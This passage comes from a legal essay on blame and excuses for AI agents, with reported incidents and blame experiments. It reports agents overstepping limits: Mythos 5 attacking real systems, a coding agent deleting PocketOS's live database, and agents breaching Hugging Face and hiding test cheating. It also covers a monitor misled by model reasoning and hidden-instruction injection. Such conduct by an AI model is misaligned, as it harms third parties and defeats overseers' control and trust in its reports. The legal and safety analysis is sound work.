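In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". An automated monitor made a similar error when the company later tested it on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which persuaded it that nothing real was at stake, but flagged about half when investigators removed that reasoning.

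The company also found faults in how it had trained and tested Mythos 5. It had produced two versions, and had trained one of them on tasks with no legitimate solution, rewarding it only for accepting failure. Staff found the other version much more usable, and the company chose it. The company now considers leaving out this training a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. Its pre-release checks had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. Many of its training tasks take place in simulations, which may make models too ready to assume they are in one.

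A person who should have seen through a fraudster's deception takes on some of the blame. But if Mythos 5 should have seen through the false instruction, attention shifts from the people who set up the test to the people who trained the model. Anthropic did both, so it bears some responsibility whether or not the model's mistake was reasonable.

### Can an AI system be blamed at all?

In *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, Stan (2026) writes that the law would be clear if a person had done what these models did, but that nobody can yet say who is liable for an autonomous agent. Before asking whether the agent has an excuse, we need to know whether it can have one at all. On Gardner's view, only a responsible agent can offer an excuse, because an excuse explains how she met the standards that apply to her. A being without the capacities needed for responsibility, such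 as a dog that bites a visitor, cannot be blamed and so has nothing to excuse.

Most legal writers put AI systems in this group. *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* (Walker-Munro and Assaad, 2022) sets out three conditions for blaming someone: she knew the relevant facts, had a suitable alternative and was free to choose it. Mythos 5 arguably had the evidence and could have stopped, so the dispute is mainly about freedom. Thomas Weigend argues in a chapter of *Human–Robot Interactions and Substantive Law* (Gless and Whalen-Bridge, 2024) that present machines cannot make free decisions. He adds that they cannot feel punished or connect a punishment with an earlier act, though he thinks later machines might.

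The first chapter of the same collection is more open to blaming machines. It argues that an advanced robot differs from an animal, a young child or a person with a severe mental illness because it can explain its choices and adjust its later decisions. A formal process could condemn what the robot did without making it suffer. This might reassure victims that they had been wronged and were not just unlucky. But the chapter concedes that the public might see a trial without punishment as pointless or even a travesty.

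The 2026 incidents give mixed evidence about whether models respond to criticism in this way. When investigators confronted the internal research model with its one-sided treatment of the evidence, it always admitted at least some bias. But when Mythos 5 had admitted possible harm and investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 percent of cases and stopped or reduced what it was doing in only 7 percent.

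On Brink and Nelkin's theory, a responsible agent can recognise that an act is wrong and act on that recognition. Mythos 5 met the first condition at least in form, since its reasoning at one point included the statement that attacking the real repository would not be acceptable. Its ability to act on such a judgment was fragile. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it 90 percent of the time when it was the most recent text in the model's context, but only 40 percent after three further turns of the model's own work.

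These results describe behaviour, and whether behaviour is enough for blame depends on the theory of blame. If blame requires consciousness or an ability to suffer, the experiments do not settle whether a model can be blamed. If responding to reasons is enough, some models may already be partly responsible, and their mistakes could then be partly excusable. Nobody has established which theory is right, but criminal courts do not need to know that to decide what Anthropic or its contractor should have done.

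### The case for punishing AI systems

Gabriel Hallevy is the best-known defender of holding AI systems criminally liable. In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), he proposes three models. In the "perpetration via another" model, a person is liable for using the AI system to commit an offence. In the "natural probable consequence" model, a person is liable for an offence that was a natural and probable result of their conduct. In the "direct liability" model, the AI system itself is liable. Hallevy argues that a system that meets every element of an offence, including the mental element, can be guilty just as a human or a company can.

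In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) take the idea of punishing AI seriously but reject it. One of their examples is Random Darknet Shopper, a program that had $100 in bitcoin a week to spend on purchases for a Swiss art exhibition. It bought some Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. In 2015 the Swiss police seized the program and its purchases, but they later returned everything except the Ecstasy. The artists had at least set up those purchases. Abbott and Sarch are more concerned with "Hard AI Crimes", where a system does something that would be criminal for a person and no identifiable human is criminally at fault.

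The 2026 incidents seem to fit that description. Offences of unauthorised access generally require intention or knowledge, so careless configuration and training would not be enough. Nothing suggests that anyone at Anthropic or its contractor meant the models to enter real systems, so there may be nobody to convict, even though a human intruder might have gone to prison.

Abbott and Sarch think convicting an AI system in such a case could express public condemnation and deter others. They compare it with convicting a company whose defective procedures cause harm that nobody can trace to one employee. They separate legal culpability from moral blame, so they do not need to show that the system is a moral agent.

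Weigend replies that companies differ from machines because they decide through human managers, who can respond to the threat of a fine, compensate victims and improve how the company works. Someone else would have to pay a fine imposed on an AI system. Deactivating or retraining the system might prevent further harm, but its developer can do either without a conviction, and calling the measure a punishment would not make it work better. Anthropic changed its training after Mythos 5, and in a simulated version of the exercise, its later models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 31 and 33 percent of runs, compared with 82 percent for Mythos 5.

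Abbott and Sarch also list the drawbacks of punishing AI, including conceptual confusion, harm to innocent people connected with the system, and pressure to give AI systems rights. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law for humans, perhaps with wider civil liability. This seems the better response to the 2026 incidents, because the organisations whose systems the models entered know which companies to claim against. The argument for punishing AI is stronger when nobody owns or controls the program, but a conviction would also be hardest to enforce in that case.

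### Mistake as a tool for engineers

An AI system's mistakes can matter even if nobody blames the system for them. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts use a system's behaviour as evidence of fault by the people who shaped it. Its pursuit of goals would stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safeguards for the standard of care. The system itself would remain property in law.

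In the 2026 incidents, this approach uses the distinction between reasonable and unreasonable mistakes to decide what to fix, rather than to judge the model. If any careful reader of the evidence would have thought the internet was simulated, engineers should correct the instructions and isolate the test. If there was good evidence that the internet was real and the model discounted it, they should change the training. If the model would have acted the same way whatever it concluded, giving it better information will not be enough.

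The stand-in for intent is less convincing. Mythos 5's great persistence in pursuing its plan does not show that anyone at Anthropic intended an attack on a real company. It is better evidence that Anthropic trained the model to persist without teaching it well enough when to stop, which is a question of negligence. Kızılırmak (2025), in *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence*, similarly looks for negligence in the people behind the machine and treats control as the basis of liability. He also considers whether some systems are useful enough for the law to permit their risks, in which case nobody would be liable.

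### Manipulated input as duress or intoxication

Manipulated input is a poor basis for a duress defense of an AI system, because duress requires a threat that the defendant understands and gives in to. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a maintenance log, and a hospital's AI agent reads them and falsely reports that a server holds no patient data. Hidden instructions like these usually contain no threat, and they work because the system treats them as coming from someone entitled to give them.

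The closest thing to pressure in the 2026 incidents was a task that the model could neither complete nor leave. When investigators replayed the internal research model's run with an option to end the task without penalty, it always took the option within four turns of finding that its target was gone. A person in its position could not plead duress, since she could have chosen to do nothing. But the developer's failure to provide a working exit looks negligent under the Learned Hand formula, because an exit is easy to provide and the model used it in every replay.

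Involuntary intoxication is a closer comparison, since an outsider interferes with how the system works. The Model Penal Code excuses a person who became intoxicated through no choice of her own, but only if she lacked substantial capacity to appreciate that her conduct was wrong or to obey the law. English law is stricter. In *R v Kingston* (1994), a man who had indecently assaulted a boy said a blackmailer had secretly drugged him first. The House of Lords restored his conviction, because an intention formed under the influence of a drug is still an intention.

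Hidden instructions, however, give a system false information about whose orders it is following and usually leave its abilities intact, so deception describes them better than intoxication. Tampering with a system's training is more like drugging it, because this can change its behavior across many situations. Anthropic showed this effect by training a variant of Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in its tasks. The variant carried out a simulated attack on the company Hugging Face in 38 percent of runs, while none of Anthropic's ordinary models did so in any run.

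The attacker is the main offender whichever comparison we use. The opening chapter in Gless and Whalen-Bridge points out that a person who commits a crime with a tool is liable whether the tool is a gun or an intelligent machine. If the system were a responsible agent, it might count as the attacker's innocent agent, and the result for the attacker would be much the same.

The developer should not share any excuse the system might have. A guest at a party has little reason to expect that someone will drug her drink, but a company whose agent reads emails and maintenance logs should expect hostile text. The developer's blame depends on whether it took reasonable precautions against such attacks. If it did, and the attacker used a method that nobody could have foreseen, the developer has a good defense of its own. If it left a known weakness open, the system's inability to resist the attack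 counts against the developer.

### Low capability as diminished capacity

A developer might also argue that its system was not capable enough to understand the danger. A serious impairment can reduce a person's blame because she did not choose it and had to live with it. With an AI system, however, the developer decided when it was good enough to sell, and the deployer decided what work to give it. Gardner's view of the frightened soldier, that unfitness for a role is no excuse, also applies here, except that a machine's unfitness counts against whoever put it in the role.

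A partial excuse based on low capability would also reward the wrong developers. One that sold a weak agent for hospital work would face less blame than one that sold a strong agent, even though the weak agent was more dangerous to patients. A developer should be able to cite its agent's limits in its defense only if it disclosed them clearly. If it warned hospitals not to use the agent on systems that support patient care, and this hospital used it on them anyway, much of the blame belongs to the hospital.

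Low capability does not explain the Mythos 5 incident well. Fresh copies of the same model could usually recognise the evidence, so the model had the ability but failed to use it, which is no excuse on Brink and Nelkin's theory. Its earlier actions seem to have made it worse at using that ability, which is more like an operator losing concentration than one who could never do the job.

Weigend compares a company's responsibility for its machines with a parent's for a small child or an owner's for a dog. Nobody can predict everything a dog will do, but its owner can train and supervise it, and the case for holding him liable is stronger if he knew it tended to bite. Weigend would still require at least negligence in designing, programming or controlling the machine, because he fears criminal liability without fault would discourage useful technology. On this approach, Anthropic's assessment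 makes a repetition harder to excuse, because the company now knows that its models, even the newer ones, sometimes explain away evidence that they are affecting real systems.

### The misinformed hospital agent

Suppose the hospital's inventory listed the server as unused, and the agent repeated this to the operator. If the agent had no other information, its statement had the form of a reasonable mistake, and the fault lies with whoever should have updated the inventory. If the agent could also see readings arriving from the bedside monitors and discounted them, the developer has to explain why it sold an agent that did this. The developer could not simply answer that the agent acted on its own, a defence some legislatures have already barred.

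If the operator reasonably relied on the agent's statement, she keeps her excuse whether the agent had been misinformed or had ignored the evidence it had, because neither finding changes what she knew. The hospital and the developer may argue over the agent's records for years, but she should not have to wait for the result to learn whether she was at fault.

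## Statutes that settle in advance who is excused

A legislature can decide before an accident who will answer for what a machine does, so that people don't have to wait to find out. In Britain, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives the person in the driving seat immunity from many driving offences while an authorised system drives. California's AB 316 instead takes an excuse away, by barring developers, deployers and operators sued over harm done by AI from arguing in their defence that the AI did it on its own.

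### The person in the driving seat

The Act calls the protected person the "user-in-charge". She must be in an authorised vehicle with its self-driving feature switched on, and in a position to control the vehicle but not controlling it. While these conditions hold, she commits no offence "arising from the way in which a vehicle is driven". She does not have to show that she was alert or that the car misled her. In Duff's terms, she has nothing to answer for and so needs no excuse.

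Her immunity depends on whether a minister has already authorised the car. Under Part 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the minister may do so only if the car can travel safely and legally without anyone watching the road, ready to step in. The minister must write the safety principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Uber's test car in Tempe relied on Vasquez to watch the road, so a British operator in the same job would not qualify for immunity.

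| What happens | Does the immunity cover the user? |
|---|---|
| The car speeds while driving itself | Yes |
| The user is drunk or has no licence | Not for offences concerning her condition or qualifications |
| The car uses a toll road and nobody pays | No |
| The car stops illegally and the user walks away from it | No |
| The user has tampered with the car so that it drives itself where it is not authorised to | No |
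| The user takes over, and a collision results from something the car did earlier | Yes, unless her own careless driving contributed |
| The car has asked her to take over, and her time to do so has run out | No, unless the car failed in its duty to cope without her |

A user who is charged must prove that she was the user-in-charge and that her time to take over had not run out. If it had run out and she blames the car for failing to cope, she only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. English law treats duress in this second way.

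The Act also lets a user keep her immunity if the minister withdraws her car's authorisation and she could not reasonably be expected to know. Parliament has in effect decided in advance that believing the car is still authorised is a reasonable mistake.

### When the car asks for help

When a car needs its user to drive, it issues a "transition demand", which starts a period for her to take control. The Act requires this period to be "long enough" for her to get ready and take over, but does not fix it in seconds. The minister must also, as far as is reasonably practicable, set requirements so that users, including those with disabilities, can perceive the demand and the car keeps driving safely until the period ends. The car must then alert the user again and deal safely with the situation if she still does not respond.

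These requirements address most of the problems with the 60-second timer in variant A of the hospital example. That timer might be too short for a proper check, and letting it run out might be unsafe. Under the British scheme, the manufacturer must ensure that missing a deadline is safe before the car goes on the road. Uber's alert in Tempe, by contrast, came too late to be useful.

Once the period ends, the law treats the user much like any other driver. If she sleeps through the demand and the car causes a collision, a court can consider whether she drove carelessly. The Act has no exception for a user who could not respond, for instance because of a seizure, so that user would have to rely on the ordinary defences.

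### Who answers instead

Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", named on a public register, which has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle still meets the self-driving test. This will often be the manufacturer. The entity must have a good reputation and enough money to meet its obligations. The minister can suspend or withdraw the authorisation without the entity's consent if the vehicle commits a traffic infraction. Vehicles that carry no user-in-charge, such as driverless taxis, also need a licensed operator to detect and deal with problems during the journey.

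If a car runs a red light, the company may face a compliance notice, a fine or an order to put things right, as Ashfords' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 revolutionising the future of transportation* explains. The company does not simply take over the user's criminal liability, though criminal liability is possible in more serious cases, such as when false safety information leads to a death. Injured people can claim from insurers under a 2018 statute, according to Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability*. The scheme separates compensating the victim from punishing the driver, and can leave nobody guilty of the driving offence.

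Most of this is not yet in force. In June 2026, the official text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* still contained provisions that had not commenced. At the end of May, these included all of Part 1, and without authorised vehicles nobody can be a user-in-charge. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* gives 2027 as the government's target for implementation. Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* records that new rules against tampering with self-driving equipment took effect on 1 January 2026. Digital Policy Alert also lists a permit scheme for automated passenger services from 15 May. From 7 January 2027, regulations will restrict companies from marketing driver-assistance systems as self-driving, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*.

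### California's barred defence

AB 316 bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). Its definition of AI covers systems with varying levels of autonomy (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*), so a company cannot escape the rule by arguing that its product is highly independent.

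Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, was thinking partly of chatbots that had encouraged children to harm themselves. Her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) quotes her calling it a "simple but powerful guardrail". The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), as Krell introduced it in January 2025, contained the ban without any list of the defences that remained. Amendments in September clarified this, according to a floor analysis by the California Legislature. Defendants can still use any other defence and offer evidence about three matters in particular:

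- causation, for example that the patient's injury would have happened even if the server had stayed on;
- foreseeability, for example that no reasonable developer could have expected the agent to behave as it did;
- the fault of any other person or organisation.

AB 316 applies only to civil suits and does not by itself make anyone liable. The plaintiff still has to prove negligence, a defective product or some other wrong. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the ban "narrow but targeted", which seems right.

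The exception for foreseeability may make the ban even narrower than it looks. A developer may not tell a jury, "Our agent did this on its own," but it may use much the same evidence to argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. The second argument concerns what the developer could have known, which is a proper question in a negligence case. A judge will have to stop lawyers from using it to bring back the first argument. The foreseeability argument should also become harder to make as more agents cause harm in similar ways.

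The hospital operator also "used" AI, so the ban would apply to her if the patient sued her in California. It would make little difference to her, because her defence in variant B, that she reasonably believed a false statement, is about her own care rather than the agent's independence.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, gave a first-hand account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent came from Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

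The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the software that programmers use for testing. When a login credential did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It searched for an access token, a digital key that lets a program send commands, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web addresses, and he wrote that nothing had warned him it could also delete data. One command erased the live database, along with the backups, which Railway kept on the same volume.

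The deletion took nine seconds, and neither Railway's system nor the agent prompted anyone to confirm it. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the staff had no record of their bookings. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup and began reconstructing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Crane and Railway told Leib that the lost data was later restored (*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, 2026).

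Excuse doctrine barely applies in this case, because nobody at PocketOS decided to delete the database. Courts use the doctrine to judge whether fear, haste, false information or exhaustion explains a human decision. If an employee had approved the deletion, we could ask what the screen had shown her and how long she had to read it. But judging Crane by those nine seconds would be pointless, because he did not know that anything was happening.

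The relevant human decisions came earlier. Someone at PocketOS left a powerful token where the agent could find it. Crane might say he made a reasonable mistake about what the token could do, but that would excuse only the decision to keep it there. Railway had designed tokens with no limits on their powers and a delete command that required no confirmation. Cursor had built an agent that could act on a guess, and Anthropic had trained the model inside it. These decisions seem to raise ordinary questions of negligence and product design.

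Suppose one of the rental businesses sued under California law. Anthropic and Cursor developed the AI, and PocketOS used it, so none of them could defend itself by arguing that the agent had acted autonomously. PocketOS could still blame Railway for the token and Cursor for the agent. Cursor could reply that PocketOS had left the token within the agent's reach and had no recent backup elsewhere. Anthropic could argue that better controls around its model would have prevented the loss. California courts also often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases, and AB 316 does not change that.

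Railway supplied the storage and not the agent, so the ban may not apply to it, and it could perhaps argue that somebody else's autonomous software caused the loss. That argument would be weak if Railway should have made deletion harder, particularly as Crane says the company was encouraging customers to connect AI agents to its service. But Railway may be free to make the argument, because the ban depends on a defendant's relationship to the AI, while much of the danger came from the system the AI acted on.

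Crane emphasized a "confession" the agent produced when he asked why it had deleted the volume. The agent stated that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and that it had broken its rules. Such a statement from a human employee could be strong evidence against her, but an agent's later explanation is much weaker evidence of what caused its behaviour. Anthropic learned this when it relied too heavily on what Claude said it had believed during the security tests. The record of commands, the token and the missing confirmation step are better evidence, and they mostly concern people and companies.

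### Ferguson's objection to blaming the tool

At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" (Brinsa, 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*). If someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, Ferguson said, nobody asks what to do about the tool. According to Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, he thinks companies describe agents in human terms to avoid liability for what the companies themselves caused. He also said that when AI companies had claimed a system was out of control, audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told.

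That last claim does not fit the PocketOS incident, where by Crane's account nobody had told the agent to delete anything. Brinsa points out that the agent broke its written rules but stayed within the access it had been given. The companies and people who supplied that access gave the agent its power to cause harm, whether or not it followed instructions. This supports Ferguson's conclusion, but for a different reason.

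The agents in the year's largest incident are also hard to describe as tools following orders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chris Painter, the president of the AI evaluation organisation METR, told a Senate subcommittee that about 700 agents took part and that agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating on the tests (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

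Treating software as an actor does not always help the company behind it. In a discrimination case against the HR software company Workday, a court let claims proceed on the theory that its screening tool had acted as an agent of the employers who used it. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) explains that this exposed Workday to direct liability. Ferguson's warning is more useful against a company that treats its agent as an independent wrongdoer and offers nobody to answer for it.

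His remarks are not law, and he does not think providers are liable for everything their products do. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews, because he thought the agency had not shown that the tool caused enough harm. He also thought a provider should be liable for customers' misuse only if it knew or had reason to know of their unlawful purpose. He prefers to use the FTC's existing powers over unfair and deceptive practices, and the agency has opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic.

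### Gaps in the existing law

Several lawyers doubt that existing law is enough. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes intentional access without permission. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not look to the current statute for hacks by AI agents (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears an agent might do something for which a person would be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable".

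Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, disagrees about intent. He told Johnson that only the first company whose agent hacked someone could say it did not know this was possible. He thinks that after several incidents, another would be at least "knowing". His argument works well for negligence and recklessness, but less well for a statute that requires intentional access. A company can know that one of its agents will probably break into something this year without intending any particular break-in.

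Current law applies more easily to AI agents when they do what their makers want. In March 2026 a federal court issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, whose shopping agent logged into customers' Amazon accounts at their request. According to PYMNTS, the customers' permission was not enough because Amazon had not given its own. Perplexity had designed its agent to enter those accounts, so the court did not have to look for intent in the software.

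Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate subcommittee that negligence, product liability and consumer protection law might all apply to the Hugging Face incident. He still prefers new legislation, because otherwise the courts will produce "a lot of confusing case law". He proposed strict liability when agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that he also suggested letting victims of agents' cyberattacks sue under the federal hacking statute. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care.

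### Fixed rules or case-by-case excuses

Fixed rules are easier to predict, and Hart valued predictability in criminal law. Under the British Act, a user can know before she sets off that she won't be charged for what the car does on its own. Bawa-Garba had no such certainty, since prosecutors told her she wouldn't be charged and later changed their minds. But how predictable a rule is depends on its terms. British courts may still have to decide whether a transition period was "long enough", and AB 316 leaves most of a negligence case as uncertain as before.

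A fixed rule is less sensitive to what a particular person deserves. Suppose a user-in-charge sees her self-driving car heading towards a child, has time to brake and does nothing. Excuse doctrine would not help her, because she was calm, well informed and able to act. Yet the immunity seems to cover her, since any driving offence would arise from how the car was driven. Parliament could reasonably let an occasional blameworthy user escape liability to protect many users who trusted a car the government had approved.

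The same immunity would be harder to justify for the hospital operator. The British user is immune because the car must be safe without anyone watching, whereas the hospital employs its operator because it does not trust the agent to act alone. If nothing she approved could count against her, she would have less reason to check. A better rule would make her immunity conditional. The law could require that each request list the patients who depend on the server, that the operator have enough time to confirm the list, and that the server stay on if she does not answer. An operator who followed the procedure would be immune, and one whose employer had not met these requirements could still rely on the ordinary excuses.

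Such a rule would also encourage developers and deployers to design the job properly, which a later verdict on the operator does only indirectly. Strict liability would create a stronger incentive, because developers would pay even when nobody could prove they had been careless. But it might also discourage useful products whose rare failures no developer could prevent. Ohm's version reduces this problem by covering only grave harms, which would include the hospital patient's but probably not PocketOS's. Neither version of strict liability would establish whether the operator deserved blame.

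AB 316 may give companies a reason to add a person who can be blamed. A company gains nothing in court by arguing that its agent acted independently, without human approval, but it can still argue in its defence that other people were at fault. Crane wants cloud providers to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete. This would probably have saved his database if the request had clearly stated that the live data and every backup would be deleted. If it had shown only the volume's long identification code, a busy employee might have approved the deletion, and each company could then have blamed that employee for the loss.

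## Experiments on how people divide blame

If cloud providers required a person to confirm every deletion, as Jer Crane wants, people could blame that person whenever a confirmed deletion went wrong. Whether they would blame that person more than the agent or the companies matters in court, because jurors decide what was reasonable partly by their own sense of fairness. Psychologists have mostly studied this question by giving volunteers short fictional cases, called vignettes, and asking them to rate or divide the blame.

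The best-known early result comes from *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018; published in a journal in 2020), which described crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared the driving. One drove, and the other had to step in if the driver made a mistake. When only one made a mistake, people blamed a human about as much as a machine. When the driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the backup failed to step in, people blamed the machine less than the human, by about 17 points out of 100 in the first study.

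People seemed to blame the machine less when a human shared the driving. Its blame score was 76 when the car drove itself, 60 when a human was the backup and 49 when a human was the main driver. These scores combined blame for the car and for the company that made it, so the company benefited too. People had rated humans and machines as equally competent, so a perceived difference in competence can't explain the gap. But the gap disappeared in a third study, where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five.

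In Tempe, too, both the car and its operator failed to prevent the crash. Likewise, if a hospital operator approved an agent's bad request, both would have failed. The result is what one would expect from the idea of the moral crumple zone, but it covers only one kind of case.

### Having only one option

Most of this research asks people to judge a stranger. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) instead put 274 people in the position of an autonomous delivery drone's operator and asked how responsible they felt. Each person watched ten 40-second videos from the drone. In each video, a sound signalled a problem, such as bad weather, and ten seconds later the picture stopped and six actions appeared. The person had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

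A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe. Participants could choose from one, two, four or six actions, depending on their group. In the first nine flights, the available actions always included the right one, but in the tenth every action led to a crash. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they agreed that they were responsible for the crash.

People with only one option felt less responsible than everyone else. They also felt less strongly that they had caused the crash, or that they could have foreseen or understood it. Having two, four or six options made no difference to how responsible people felt.

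It is less clear whether participants held the AI responsible instead. According to the abstract, judgments of the AI and its developer did not change between the groups. That is true of the developer, but in the results section, ratings of the AI differed significantly between the group with one option and the group with six.

Nobody could have saved the drone on the last flight, however many options they had. People with several options still felt more responsible, so the feeling seems to have depended on apparent choice. But these groups had also made more mistakes on the earlier flights, and may have been thinking of those when they answered.

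Even the people with one option could refuse it, but they did so in only 22 of 700 decisions, and refusing would not have saved the drone. The hospital operator has two buttons, approve and refuse. She has a real choice if refusing leaves the server safely on, but she is closer to the people with one option if the agent will go ahead whatever she presses.

Having a second option was enough to make people feel responsible, and Faas and colleagues warn that designers might add a useless option for that reason. The operator would then feel guilty about an accident she could not have prevented, and her employer could cite the choice it had given her.

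Observers may still blame someone even when they can see that she was less able to act. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, told 250 people about a car that had driven itself for a long time and then asked its driver to take over immediately. The driver failed to, and the car crashed. In some versions she had been paying attention, while in others she had been looking for a podcast or reading the news on the car's screen, or her mind had wandered to dinner or holiday plans.

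Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to avoid the crash. They still blamed her about ten points more than an attentive driver, and did not shift any blame to the car or its manufacturer. They also blamed daydreaming about as much as deliberately using the screen. Theories that require a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing would distinguish these cases, because a driver can decide not to read the news but cannot decide never to daydream. Participants may have thought that staying alert was the driver's job, just as Gardner thinks staying calm is a soldier's job.

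### When nobody knows whose mistake it was

After an accident, it may be impossible to tell whether the person or the AI made the mistake. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on such cases, with 1,801 people. Participants read about a two-member team that processed loan applications at a bank. One member was human, and the other was either a second human or an AI system. An audit held the team responsible for an error, such as discriminating against applicants, but did not identify which member had caused it. Participants used a slider to divide the responsibility between the two members.

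In every comparison, participants gave the human a larger share of the blame when the human was paired with an AI rather than another person. The difference ranged from 7 to 14 points out of 100. For example, an employee called Jo received 64 points when paired with an AI and 55 when paired with a colleague. People who imagined themselves in Jo's place gave themselves 56 points when paired with an AI and 45 when paired with a colleague. The pattern was much the same for a minor filing error as for falsified financial information.

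The effect is surprising because people usually try to avoid blame, and an AI would seem easy to blame. But in the first experiment, people paired with an AI still put slightly more than half of the responsibility on it. They gave themselves 48 points, compared with 41 when the partner was a human colleague.

Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see an AI as less free to act than a human. In their second experiment, perceived autonomy statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. Beliefs about whether the other team member had a mind did not explain the effect, and neither did a feeling that AI threatened people's own worth. The evidence for autonomy is only suggestive, because the researchers measured perceived autonomy after people had assigned responsibility. People who had just blamed the human might have described her as more autonomous to justify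 their answer.

The slider also did not let participants blame the bank that had created the team or the developer of the AI. Some may have given points to the human because they thought blaming software was pointless, though they would have preferred to blame a company. The result is therefore better evidence of how people divide blame between an operator and an AI than of how much blame they think the operator deserves overall.

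### Who chose the harmful means

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) removed the uncertainty about who had done what. In their vignettes, either a man called Henry Brown or the AI system he deals with hacks hundreds of bank accounts. About 50 to 80 people read each version and rated Brown and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they could blame both heavily, or neither.

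| What happened | Blame for Brown | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Brown tells the AI to hack the bank, and it does | 87 | 47 |
| Brown asks the AI to make money quickly, and it decides to hack the bank | 50 | 74 |
| Brown mentions that he wants to fund a political campaign, and the AI decides by itself to get money by hacking the bank | 49 | 73 |
| The AI tells Brown to hack the bank, and he does | 87 | 57 |
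| The AI tells Brown to make money quickly, and he decides to hack the bank | 94 | 26 |

When only Brown, the human, or only the AI chose the crime, people put most of the blame on the one who chose it. When one gave a criminal instruction and the other carried it out, people blamed Brown more than the AI in either role. Brown's blame score for following orders was 87, compared with 47 for the AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as free to refuse an instruction and an AI as largely controlled by the person who gives it.

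Participants also gave Brown about 50 points for an innocent request. He had asked only for money, and a criminal court would struggle to find that he intended a crime, but participants did not treat his lack of criminal intent as a full excuse. Perhaps some thought he should have foreseen what a powerful AI might do with such a vague instruction, or blamed him for setting events in motion.

In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the developer. In one version, Brown ordered the hack, and the developer had released the system despite tests showing that it could help attack banks. People gave Brown 88 points of blame, the developer 78 and the AI 49. In a second version, Brown had only asked for money, and the developer had not tested the system properly. Brown's blame was 36, compared with 50 when the vignette left out the developer, even though in the new version Brown had also gone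 shopping and left the AI unsupervised.

If jurors react the same way, an operator has good reason to want them to hear about the developer. Hadiza Bawa-Garba's jury never saw the hospital's investigation into its own failures, and a trial of Rafaela Vasquez would have had only one defendant. A judge can tell jurors not to compare the accused with absent parties, but their judgment of her conduct may still depend on whether they know what those parties did.

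### One juror's percentages

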